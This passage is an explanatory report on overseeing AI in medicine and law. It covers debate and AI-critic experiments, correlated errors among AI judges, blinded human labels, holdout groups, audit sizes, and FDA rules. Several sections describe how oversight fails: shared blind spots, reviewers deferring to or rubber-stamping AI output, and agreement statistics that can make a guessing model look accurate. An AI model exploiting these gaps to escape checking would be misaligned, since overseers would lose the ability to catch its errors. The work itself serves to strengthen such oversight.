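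The lists did not improve accuracy. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people who did not. GPT-4 had been right 75% of the time, so anyone could have matched or slightly beaten these results by copying its answers without doing any research. Specialists judged that, when GPT-4 was wrong, only 39% of its suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

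After their research, people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Many explained that they had found nothing to contradict it. Finding nothing is weak evidence if mistakes are hard to find. Suppose 100 careful people are each 75% confident in an answer that is in fact wrong, and a search reveals the mistake one time in five. Twenty of them find it and lose all confidence. The other 80 should become slightly more confident, at about 79%. Average confidence should fall to about 63%. The rise in the study suggests that people gave too much weight to whatever supported GPT-4's answer. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 of the questions, and those questions may have been unusually misleading.

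A professional who reads an AI's answer before checking it is in a similar position to these freelancers, though most professionals know far more about their field than the freelancers did. The experiment also did not test a debate of several rounds. Recchia and colleagues recommend open consultancy as the standard comparison. They knew of no published test in which human judges using an oversight method had done better than judges who only had an advanced model's honest answer.

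### AI systems that look for mistakes

An AI critic can make review easier if it finds errors that the reviewer would miss and describes them well enough for the reviewer to check. *FindTheFlaws*, by Recchia and colleagues, measured both abilities using solutions in which experts had marked the errors. Models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, had to judge whether each solution or sentence was sound and then explain any error they found.

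The table compares the best model on each task with the experts who attempted it. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. It is high if a checker accepts most of the sound work and most of what it accepts is sound.

| Material | F1, best model | F1, experts | Errors explained correctly, best model | Errors explained correctly, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers to hard medical exam questions | 0.94 | 0.55 | 80% | 34% |
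| Sentences about surgery | 0.94 | 0.94 | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about American law | 0.90 | 0.91 | 82% | 59% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 0.97 | 0.89 | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | not measured | not measured | 40% | 26% |

The expert on the medical exam questions was a single clinician, while the surgery scores came from a majority vote of three, so part of the difference between those two rows may reflect the benefit of using a panel. The law data covered only 40 answers, so its figures are imprecise. Another language model checked whether each explanation matched the experts' description of the error, so the scoring may have favoured the way AI systems write.

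The results still suggest that a current AI critic could find many errors that an individual professional would miss. Models and experts both did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for the wrong reason. This matters for training because a system rewarded for a correct conclusion may learn the bad reasoning behind it and reuse that reasoning where it leads to the wrong answer.

GPT-4o was much better at recognising flawed science solutions than at identifying the error in them. A doctor who learns from an AI critic only that a report is probably wrong has to repeat the whole analysis or trust the critic. If the critic flags the dose in one sentence as ten times too high, the doctor can look up the dose.

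The study did not test whether people made better decisions with the critics' help. A critic that finds nothing could also make a reviewer less careful. This seems to have happened to the mammogram readers in Taib and colleagues' study when an AI gave the all-clear.

### When the checkers share the same errors

A second AI system is useful as a critic only if it catches mistakes that the first one makes. Suppose the first drafts 1,000 reports, 50 of which contain a serious error, and the critic normally catches 80% of such errors. If the critic's blind spots are unrelated to the first system's, ten errors remain. If half of the errors come from a gap in knowledge that both systems share, the critic misses all 25 of those and a fifth of the rest, so 30 remain.

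Debate has the same weakness. Irving and colleagues recommend using two copies of the same system, so that neither is strong enough to tell lies the other cannot refute. But two copies have the same blind spots. If both learned from hospital records that leave out tumours behind the heart, neither will point one out to the judge. Systems from different companies may differ more, but they can still share errors if they learned from the same textbooks, websites or hospital data.

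AI judges make correlated errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) had AI judges from four companies assess medical AI systems and tested whether judges favoured systems from their own company. Because of the correlated errors, the study treated agreement between judges as a sign of consistency only. It also had three people assess 50 of the answers without seeing the judges' verdicts.

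Carro and colleagues found that AI judges can benefit more from discussion when a panel mixes different models. They gave panels of seven AI judges opposing beliefs, had them read a debate and then let them discuss it. When all seven were copies of the same model, judges in the minority who were right gave up their answer 16.5% of the time, while those who were wrong corrected theirs only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different invented personal backgrounds, these rates were 11.1% and 27.8%. Discussion raised the mixed panels' accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% and slightly lowered that of the identical ones. Because the researchers planted the beliefs, the experiment does not show how often different models share errors they learned in training.

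### What would work in a clinic or a law firm

Debate works best when the evidence can be quoted. A computer can check that a clause appears in a contract, and a judge can read it. A debater can point to part of a scan, but the judge still has to recognise what is there. Some disputes about images can be settled by a simple observation, such as whether a spot continues into the next image. Others depend on experience from reading thousands of scans, and nobody has shown that a debate can replace it.

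Debate also takes time. Each session in Rahman and colleagues' study took about 11 minutes. At that rate, debating the mammograms of all 53,043 women in the AI-supported group of the Swedish MASAI trial would take about 9,700 hours. Debating only the 7% with the highest risk score would take about 680 hours, but would leave out the cancers that the AI had wrongly scored as low risk. If developers use debate only for training, as Irving and colleagues proposed, people have to judge only a sample of debates. Debate is therefore more practical for improving a system than for checking its advice on every patient.

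Courts have long used a procedure similar to debate. Irving and colleagues consider legal argument a useful analogy because expert witnesses explain technical matters to judges and jurors who know little about them. But a lawyer has to argue for the client, whereas debaters in the original proposal can choose any answer, even the same one. Rahman and Carro assigned the sides, so their experiments were more like a trial than the original proposal was. Courts also provide little evidence about how often the better argument is the true one, because there is usually no independent answer to check a ruling against.

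A doctor giving a second opinion ideally examines the patient before hearing what the first doctor thinks, and gains nothing by disagreeing. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) proposes something similar for AI systems. If two systems disagree about a case, they try to work out the right answer together instead of defending fixed positions, and a weaker judge decides after reading their discussion. The method applies only when the systems disagree, so it cannot reveal errors they share.

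The trial by Everett and colleagues combined a second opinion with AI-assisted review. GPT-4 compared its own analysis with the clinician's in a table, with the evidence for and against each diagnosis, and the clinician could discuss the comparison before giving a final answer. The clinician was also defending their own opinion, unlike the judge in a debate.

The trial also showed that an AI's second opinion can depend on the first. The researchers compared 58 cases in which either the clinician or the model had gone first. The model's list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 3% of cases when the model went first, and in 48% when it had already received the clinician's answers, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. A hospital that wants two independent opinions therefore has to hide the doctor's answer from the AI as well as the AI's answer from the doctor.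 It can easily do the former by running the model before the doctor enters anything.

Testing whether any of these methods works requires answers that have been verified some other way. Rahman and colleagues could measure the effect of debate because experts had already checked the claims, and Recchia and colleagues knew when GPT-4 was wrong because specialists had verified the answers. A hospital could test debate on old scans with biopsy results or years of follow-up, using trainees as judges. The test would need to include hard cases, because honest debaters may lose their advantage as questions get harder.

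## Keeping a supply of independent human judgment

Hospitals can test debate on old scans only because somebody established what those scans showed. To get such answers for new patients and new scanners, a hospital has to keep some human work free of the AI's influence. Some ways of doing this take only a little extra time, while others withhold the AI from patients it might have helped.

### Hiding the AI's answer

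The simplest method is to record the professional's answer before showing the AI's. A radiologist reads the scan, enters a finding that the software locks, and only then sees the AI's finding. A lawyer can likewise list a contract's risky clauses before opening the AI's review. The patient or client still benefits from the AI. The professional's first answer is an independent label as long as the AI did not decide which cases the professional saw or in what order.

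Having people answer before they see the AI's output takes more time, because they have to do the whole task unaided. The MASAI trial reduced the number of readings by using the AI's score to decide which mammograms needed a second radiologist, and a hospital that wanted two unaided readings of every scan would lose that saving. The order may also affect accuracy slightly. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who answered before consulting GPT-4 scored slightly lower than those who saw its opinion first. People may also put little effort into the first answer, since a doctor who knows that a better one will appear after one click has little reason to think hard.

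Blinded second readings of a random sample cost less. For example, a second radiologist who sees neither the AI's output nor the first report could reread one scan in 50. The sample has to be random because a hospital that rereads only the scans on which the doctor and the AI disagreed never examines the ones on which they agreed and were both wrong. Second readings still miss any disease that human readers overlook. They also depend on the readers' unaided skill, which may fade if they use AI on most other days.

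The main drawback of a silent trial, in which nobody sees the system's predictions, is delay, since patients go without a system that may be better than their doctors. The trial also works properly only for the first version. When a second version runs silently, doctors already see the first version's answers, which influence their labels. Scoring the second version against those labels favours it if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The developer could instead test the second version at a hospital that does not use AI yet, as long as such hospitals exist.

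Developers can also freeze a set of old, clean cases and test every version on it. Bilionis, Berrios and colleagues (2026), in *An empirical evaluation of the risks of AI model updates*, did this with a model that predicts which weeks will bring severe high blood sugar in young people with diabetes. They tested each version on a fixed group of patients and on the next group to arrive. On the fixed group, a change in score cannot come from easier or harder cases. But a frozen set lacks new kinds of cases, such as images from next year's scanner. A developer who uses the same set to choose between dozens of versions will also eventually pick one that happens to suit the cases in the set.

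### Removing and marking influenced records

Hospitals that already use AI can try to clean their records before retraining. In simulations by Adam and colleagues, the best method was to remove every patient whose death the model had predicted, but this discards many real deaths and does nothing about patients the model wrongly classified as safe.

To remove only the records that AI influenced, a hospital has to know which ones they are. For each record, its software can log the version of the AI in use, the time the AI's answer appeared on the screen, the time the doctor entered a diagnosis, and any later change. It can also mark which sentences a model drafted. Developers could then control the share of human-written reports in their training data, which He and colleagues recommended keeping at half or more.

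Marking the cases where a doctor saw the AI's answer takes little effort, but it has to start before anyone needs the marks, and they have to be kept until the outcomes are known. The marks don't show whether the answer changed the doctor's mind, and they miss indirect influence. A radiologist who has learned from months of AI output to ignore a certain kind of shadow may ignore it on a scan that no AI has read.

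### How large an audit has to be

Suppose a hospital wants to estimate its system's error rate from blinded readings of randomly chosen cases. If the true rate is *p* and the hospital wants a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d*, the number of cases it needs is about

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*)/*d*²

For an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, this gives 3.84 × 0.0196/0.000025, or about 3,000 cases. The audit would find around 60 errors, and the hospital could conclude that the true rate is probably between 1.5% and 2.5%.

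This assumes that the auditors are always right. If they make mistakes unrelated to the system's, those mistakes may cause most of their disagreements with a good system. A hospital that knows exactly how often its auditors err can correct for this, but it needs a much larger sample.

| Auditors' accuracy | Error rate before correction | Cases needed for a margin of half a point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0% | 3,000 |
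| 99% | 3.0% | 4,600 |
| 98% | 3.9% | 6,300 |
| 95% | 6.8% | 12,000 |
| 90% | 11.6% | 25,000 |

The correction is also sensitive to small mistakes about the auditors' accuracy. If the auditors are right 95% of the time but the hospital believes the figure is 96%, it will estimate the system's error rate at 3% when the true rate is 2%, no matter how many cases it audits.

A panel can reduce the work by re-examining only the cases where the auditor and the system disagree. With 3,000 cases and auditors who are right 95% of the time, there would be about 204 disagreements, and the system would be wrong in 57 of them. The panel would miss three other system errors because the auditor made the same mistake. If auditors shared half of the system's errors, the panel would miss 30.

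A random sample also contains few of the cases that matter most. If 1% of patients have a tumour and the system misses half of them, 3,000 random cases would include about 30 tumours, and the estimated share missed would have a margin of error of about 18 percentage points either way. The hospital can sample more heavily from high-risk patients and adjust for this afterwards, but it still needs to include some lower-risk patients. It also has to continue the audit after each update. To have an 80% chance of detecting that an update had raised the error rate from 2% to 3%, the hospital would need about 3,800 cases for each version, even with perfect auditors.

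### Holding patients out

A blinded reader can judge what a scan shows, but not what would have happened to a patient if nobody had acted on the AI's warning. To learn this, a hospital needs a *holdout*, a randomly chosen group of patients whose care the AI does not influence. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes how a hospital could do this for risk scores. Nobody calculates a score for the held-out patients, their doctors follow ordinary best practice, and the developers train the next version of the model only on these patients' data.

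Without a holdout, a recorded heart attack rate of 10% could mean that the doctors prevented nothing or that they halved a risk of 20%.

Patients who were scored but not treated are a poor substitute. Suppose 50 of 100 high-scoring patients would have a heart attack if untreated. Doctors treat the 60 who look sickest, including 40 of those 50. Ten of the 40 untreated patients have a heart attack, which suggests a risk of 25% instead of the true 50%. Records of who was treated don't fully solve this, because doctors often choose whom to treat for reasons they don't write down.

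A larger holdout makes the next score more accurate but leaves more people without one. If the hospital has *N* patients and holds out *n* of them, the total cost is

ℓ(*n*) = *k*₁*n* + *k*₂(*n*)(*N* − *n*)

Here *k*₁ is the average cost for a patient without a score, and *k*₂(*n*) is the average cost for a patient whose doctor uses a score trained on *n* people. As *n* grows, *k*₂(*n*) falls quickly at first and then levels off, so an intermediate *n* is best.

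Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues estimated the best holdout size for a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure during pregnancy. Aspirin reduces the risk but has slight risks of its own, so doctors give it only to women likely to need it. For a score that developers refit every five years, in a population with 400,000 pregnancies over that time, the best holdout was 10,271 women, or 2.6%. A second method gave 13,313 with almost the same number of expected cases, so the exact size matters little. Holding out too many women is safer than holding out too few, because a holdout that is too small gives everyone else a less accurate score. The researchers had no access to the original patient data, so they used synthetic data designed to resemble it.

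Holdouts suit large populations better than small ones. Under one common assumption about how fast scores improve with data, the best holdout size grows only with the square root of the population. By that rule, a clinic with 4,000 pregnancies over five years would have to hold out about 1,000, a quarter of its patients.

A holdout can also become contaminated if doctors learn how the score behaves and apply what they learned to patients without a score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning some doctors only to held-out patients, which might also preserve those doctors' unaided skills.

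Scotland provides an example of an update without a holdout. Each month, its health service calculates the risk of emergency admission for almost the whole population, and family doctors can see the scores. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) trained a new version on records from 2013 to 2018, when doctors were already using the old one. The new version might therefore underestimate the risk for patients whom doctors had helped because of a high score. The team proposed showing doctors whichever score is higher, which slightly reduces accuracy. This protects patients from a falsely low score, but the old model has to stay in service, and the next update will have the same problem. It may also be possible to update less often, since a model that the team trained once, in 2014, was no less accurate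 on patients up to 2017.

### Whether a holdout is fair to the patients in it

The obvious objection is that a hospital would be giving some patients care it believes is worse. Doctors can justify random assignment in an ordinary clinical trial because they do not know which treatment is better, but in this case they think they know.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that every alternative also harms patients. Without a holdout, the score becomes inaccurate for everyone, whereas a holdout confines the harm to a small group that still receives standard care. In the pre-eclampsia example, the researchers put the risk without a score at 2.2% in one calculation and 2.35% in another. On those figures, the held-out women would have about 17 to 32 more cases than if their doctors had used the score, while the score would prevent roughly 600 to 1,200 cases in the whole population.

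That is a strong argument for a score with modest benefits, but it weakens as the AI's advantage grows. If doctors are right 85% of the time and the AI 95%, holding out 1,000 patients means about 100 more wrong diagnoses. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues consider holdouts easiest to defend for conditions that are not life-threatening and that doctors already detect well, such as tooth decay. They acknowledge that in some settings it is unacceptable to withhold the score from anyone, and that the hospital must then accept a less accurate one. The benefit may also be too small to justify the harm. The CHARTwatch researchers expected each retraining to change their system's accuracy only slightly, so a holdout on those wards might do more harm than it prevented.

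In diagnosis, a hospital can often get an independent opinion without withholding the AI, because a reader who hasn't seen the AI's output can judge the case while the patient receives AI-supported care. The hospital has to withhold the AI only when the label is an event that treatment could change. Even then, it may be able to use the AI to score every patient and randomise how it responds to the scores. Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, consider a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. The hospital could choose at random who gets a follow-up appointment within five days. This is easier to accept if doctors are unsure whether the appointment helps.

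### Estimating accuracy when nobody is always right

Statisticians can sometimes measure the accuracy of several fallible raters without knowing a single correct answer. The method uses the pattern of their agreement. Suppose an AI system and two doctors, A and B, each answer the same yes-or-no questions, and each makes mistakes equally often on positive and negative cases. For each pair, let *c* be twice their rate of agreement minus 1. If their errors are unrelated, the AI's accuracy *a* satisfies

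(2*a* − 1)² = *c*(AI, A) × *c*(AI, B)/*c*(A, B)

If the AI agrees with A in 86% of cases and with B in 77%, and the doctors agree with each other in 74%, the three values of *c* are 0.72, 0.54 and 0.48. The right-hand side is 0.81, so 2*a* − 1 is 0.9 and the AI is right 95% of the time. (The equation would also allow an accuracy of 5%, so one has to assume that it does better than chance.)

Real raters usually make one kind of mistake more often than the other, which adds unknowns. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that two tests are enough if researchers apply both to two populations with different rates of the disease. There are six unknowns: the share of sick people each test detects, the share of healthy people each test clears, and the share of each population that is sick. In each population, people can test positive on both tests, only the first, only the second, or neither. Those four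 shares add up to 100%, so each population supplies three independent numbers, and the two together supply the six needed. Each test must be equally accurate in both populations, and the two tests' errors must be unrelated among the sick and among the healthy.

Dawid and Skene published a method for larger groups of raters in 1979. It starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote, and uses those answers to estimate how often each rater makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to the reliable raters, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

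All these methods treat agreement as evidence that the raters are right. If two people often give the same answer and their errors are unrelated, both are probably often right. But people who defer to the same AI also agree with each other, even when it is wrong. The table applies the formula for three raters to doctors who would be right 90% and 80% of the time on their own. It shows the results when they work alone and when each adopts the AI's answer in a random half of cases.

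| True accuracy of the AI | Doctors' behaviour | AI agrees with A | AI agrees with B | A agrees with B | Estimated accuracy of the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | Independent | 86% | 77% | 74% | 95% |
| 95% | Defer in half of cases | 93% | 88.5% | 84% | 99% |
| 50% (guessing) | Defer in half of cases | 75% | 75% | 68.5% | 91% |

An AI that tosses a coin appears to be right 91% of the time. Adding more cases would only make this wrong estimate more precise. A more elaborate model could include deference as another unknown, but three raters and one population provide only enough information to fit the simple model. Estimating deference as well would require additional information, such as a sample of blinded readings.

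Blinding prevents people from deferring to the AI, but it doesn't remove every shared error. A hospital that uses these methods should therefore include some cases with a biopsy or a long follow-up and check whether the estimates match those results.

### The remedies Froomkin and colleagues considered

Froomkin and colleagues considered several ways to prevent diagnostic monoculture and thought all of them were flawed. One was a control group that would receive care without AI. Besides the ethical objection, they doubted that anyone could say how large the group should be or how long it should last. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues have since worked out how large it should be for risk scores. No single control period would be enough, because each update can introduce new errors, so a hospital would need a new control group whenever it retrained the model.

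Another idea was to divide patients into "red" and "blue" teams and train a separate AI system on each. The most useful findings from each system would periodically be shared with the other, in a kind of virtual medical conference. An error that grew through retraining in one system might not appear in the other, so their disagreements could expose it. But each system would learn from less data and probably be less accurate. The two might also differ in how they trade off false alarms against missed cases, which would make them hard to compare.

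Froomkin and colleagues preferred competing AI systems that all use the full database but differ in their design. Weather forecasters already combine several hurricane models into a consensus forecast. But forecasters learn within days which model was right, and doctors usually wait longer to learn whether a diagnosis was. Competing systems that learn from the same records can also share any errors they contain. Building a diagnostic system is expensive and running it is cheap, which favours a single dominant company. Companies also treat their data as an asset to keep from rivals, so governments might have to force them to license it. Courts would have to decide whether a doctor must consult one system or several, and who is liable when the systems disagree.

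Unlike these two schemes, an expert corps would preserve human judgment. A tax on medical AI would pay for radiologists, at the National Institutes of Health or in teaching hospitals, who would check the systems, label new data, do research and help in emergencies. Froomkin and colleagues did not trust companies to employ such people. The average American MRI scanner was more than 11 years old in 2013, so a company might have to pay its experts for years before a new kind of scanner required new labels.

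They worried about how to size the corps and recruit people trained in both medicine and machine learning. The audit calculation suggests that the corps could be small. A radiologist who reads 50 scans a day for 220 days completes 11,000 a year, nearly enough for one audit if the auditors are right 95% of the time. A corps of 100 could do about 90 such audits a year. At the 2015 median salary of about $400,000, their pay would total about $40 million a year. Members would also need enough ordinary patients to keep their skills, which is an argument for placing them in hospitals.

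Froomkin and colleagues finally chose a standard of care that requires both an AI system and "meaningful" review by a doctor. They considered protecting doctors who overrule the AI, except in cases of gross negligence, but feared this would lead to too many bad overrides. They admitted that requiring a doctor would cancel much of the saving from AI, and that some patients might no longer be able to afford care. They were also unsure whether the reviews would produce enough useful labels. A doctor who catches half of the AI's errors would make 25 corrections in 1,000 cases if the AI is right 95% of the time, but only five if it is right 99% of the time.

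### Whether the required doctor would only rubber-stamp

A law can require a doctor to sign off on an AI's answers, but it is much harder to make the doctor review them carefully. Someone who reviews hundreds of answers a day and finds nearly all of them correct may start approving them without reading them. The hospital would then be paying for reviews that didn't happen, and its records would suggest that an expert had confirmed every answer. Froomkin and colleagues conceded that "meaningful" is vague, and expected courts to define it case by case. They also compared doctors with airline pilots, who must stay in the cockpit even though the autopilot does most of the flying. Pilots prevent some accidents and cause others, and experts disagree about how much skill they lose by relying on the autopilot.

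A careful reviewer can still agree with an AI almost all the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, 500 cases contain about ten errors. A careful reviewer who catches half of them overrides the AI about five times and otherwise agrees with it. That is an agreement rate of 99%, only one point below that of someone who approves everything. As AI improves, the gap shrinks and the two reviewers become harder to tell apart.

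Hospitals can measure attention directly by giving reviewers old cases that the AI got wrong and that have confirmed answers. With 100 such cases mixed into the reviewers' ordinary work, a hospital could estimate the share of these errors they catch to within about ten percentage points. Taib and colleagues tested mammogram readers in a similar way. A court could use a hospital's results on such a test to decide whether its reviews were meaningful.

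Even an attentive reviewer does not give an independent label after seeing the AI's answer. The proposed standard would help later systems more if it also required doctors to read a random share of cases unaided before seeing the AI's answer. This would cost little compared with employing a reviewer for every case.

### What regulators require

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises medical AI before companies can sell it. A law passed in December 2022 lets manufacturers get later changes approved in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that the plan describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what risks they bring. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*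 notes that these recommendations are not binding. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can retrain its system on new data without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

In the December 2024 edition of this guidance, the FDA advised companies to keep test data separate from training data and generally to collect the two at different sites. It also asked whether the reference standard was the best available way to determine the ground truth. If the standard came from clinicians' interpretations, the FDA advised the company to provide a protocol describing how those interpretations were used to set it.

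These recommendations help keep the test cases independent of the training cases, but the guidance's general section on data management does not address whether the clinicians who label the cases may have seen the AI's answer. A company could collect test scans at five new hospitals, keep them apart from its training data, and still use labels from radiologists who had the system's output on their screens. An FDA reviewer could object that this was not the best available reference standard, but the section has no rule against it.

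Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warned that advance approval could let biases introduced by updates go undetected. This may have affected few products so far, because Bilionis and colleagues report that few approved devices have any disclosed retraining after they went into use.

The American rules for monitoring after approval are less settled. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a January 2025 draft marked as not for implementation, gives advice on managing a device throughout its life. According to MedTech Dive, it covers monitoring in use, and the agency still plans a final version. That version is on the B-list of the FDA's planned guidance, which has lower priority. Fenwick's *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance* reports that the agency has also asked the public how to measure performance in practice, including through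 human expert review. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked similar questions about generative AI in a discussion paper, which has drawn more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

The United States has now authorised more than 1,600 AI medical devices, but regulators have no central way to track how they perform in use. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the FDA has commissioned a system to do so. The system's value will depend partly on what it counts as a correct answer. Feng and colleagues, half of whom worked at the FDA, explain that ordinary accuracy figures are biased once doctors act on predictions. For example, emergency staff might readmit a patient because the model had predicted a readmission, and the prediction would then count as correct.

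Hospitals that monitor their own systems have the same difficulty. Davis, Walsh and Matheny (2022), in *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools*, followed two models at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. For one of them, readmissions seemed to be falling relative to the model's predictions. That could mean that the hospital was preventing readmissions or that the model had become less accurate. Davis and colleagues listed such feedback among the problems that hospitals had no established way to handle. They also noted that small hospitals may have too few cases to distinguish a real decline from chance, and suggested that hospitals pool their data. A pooled audit could reach 3,000 cases quickly, but its average might hide a failure at one small hospital.
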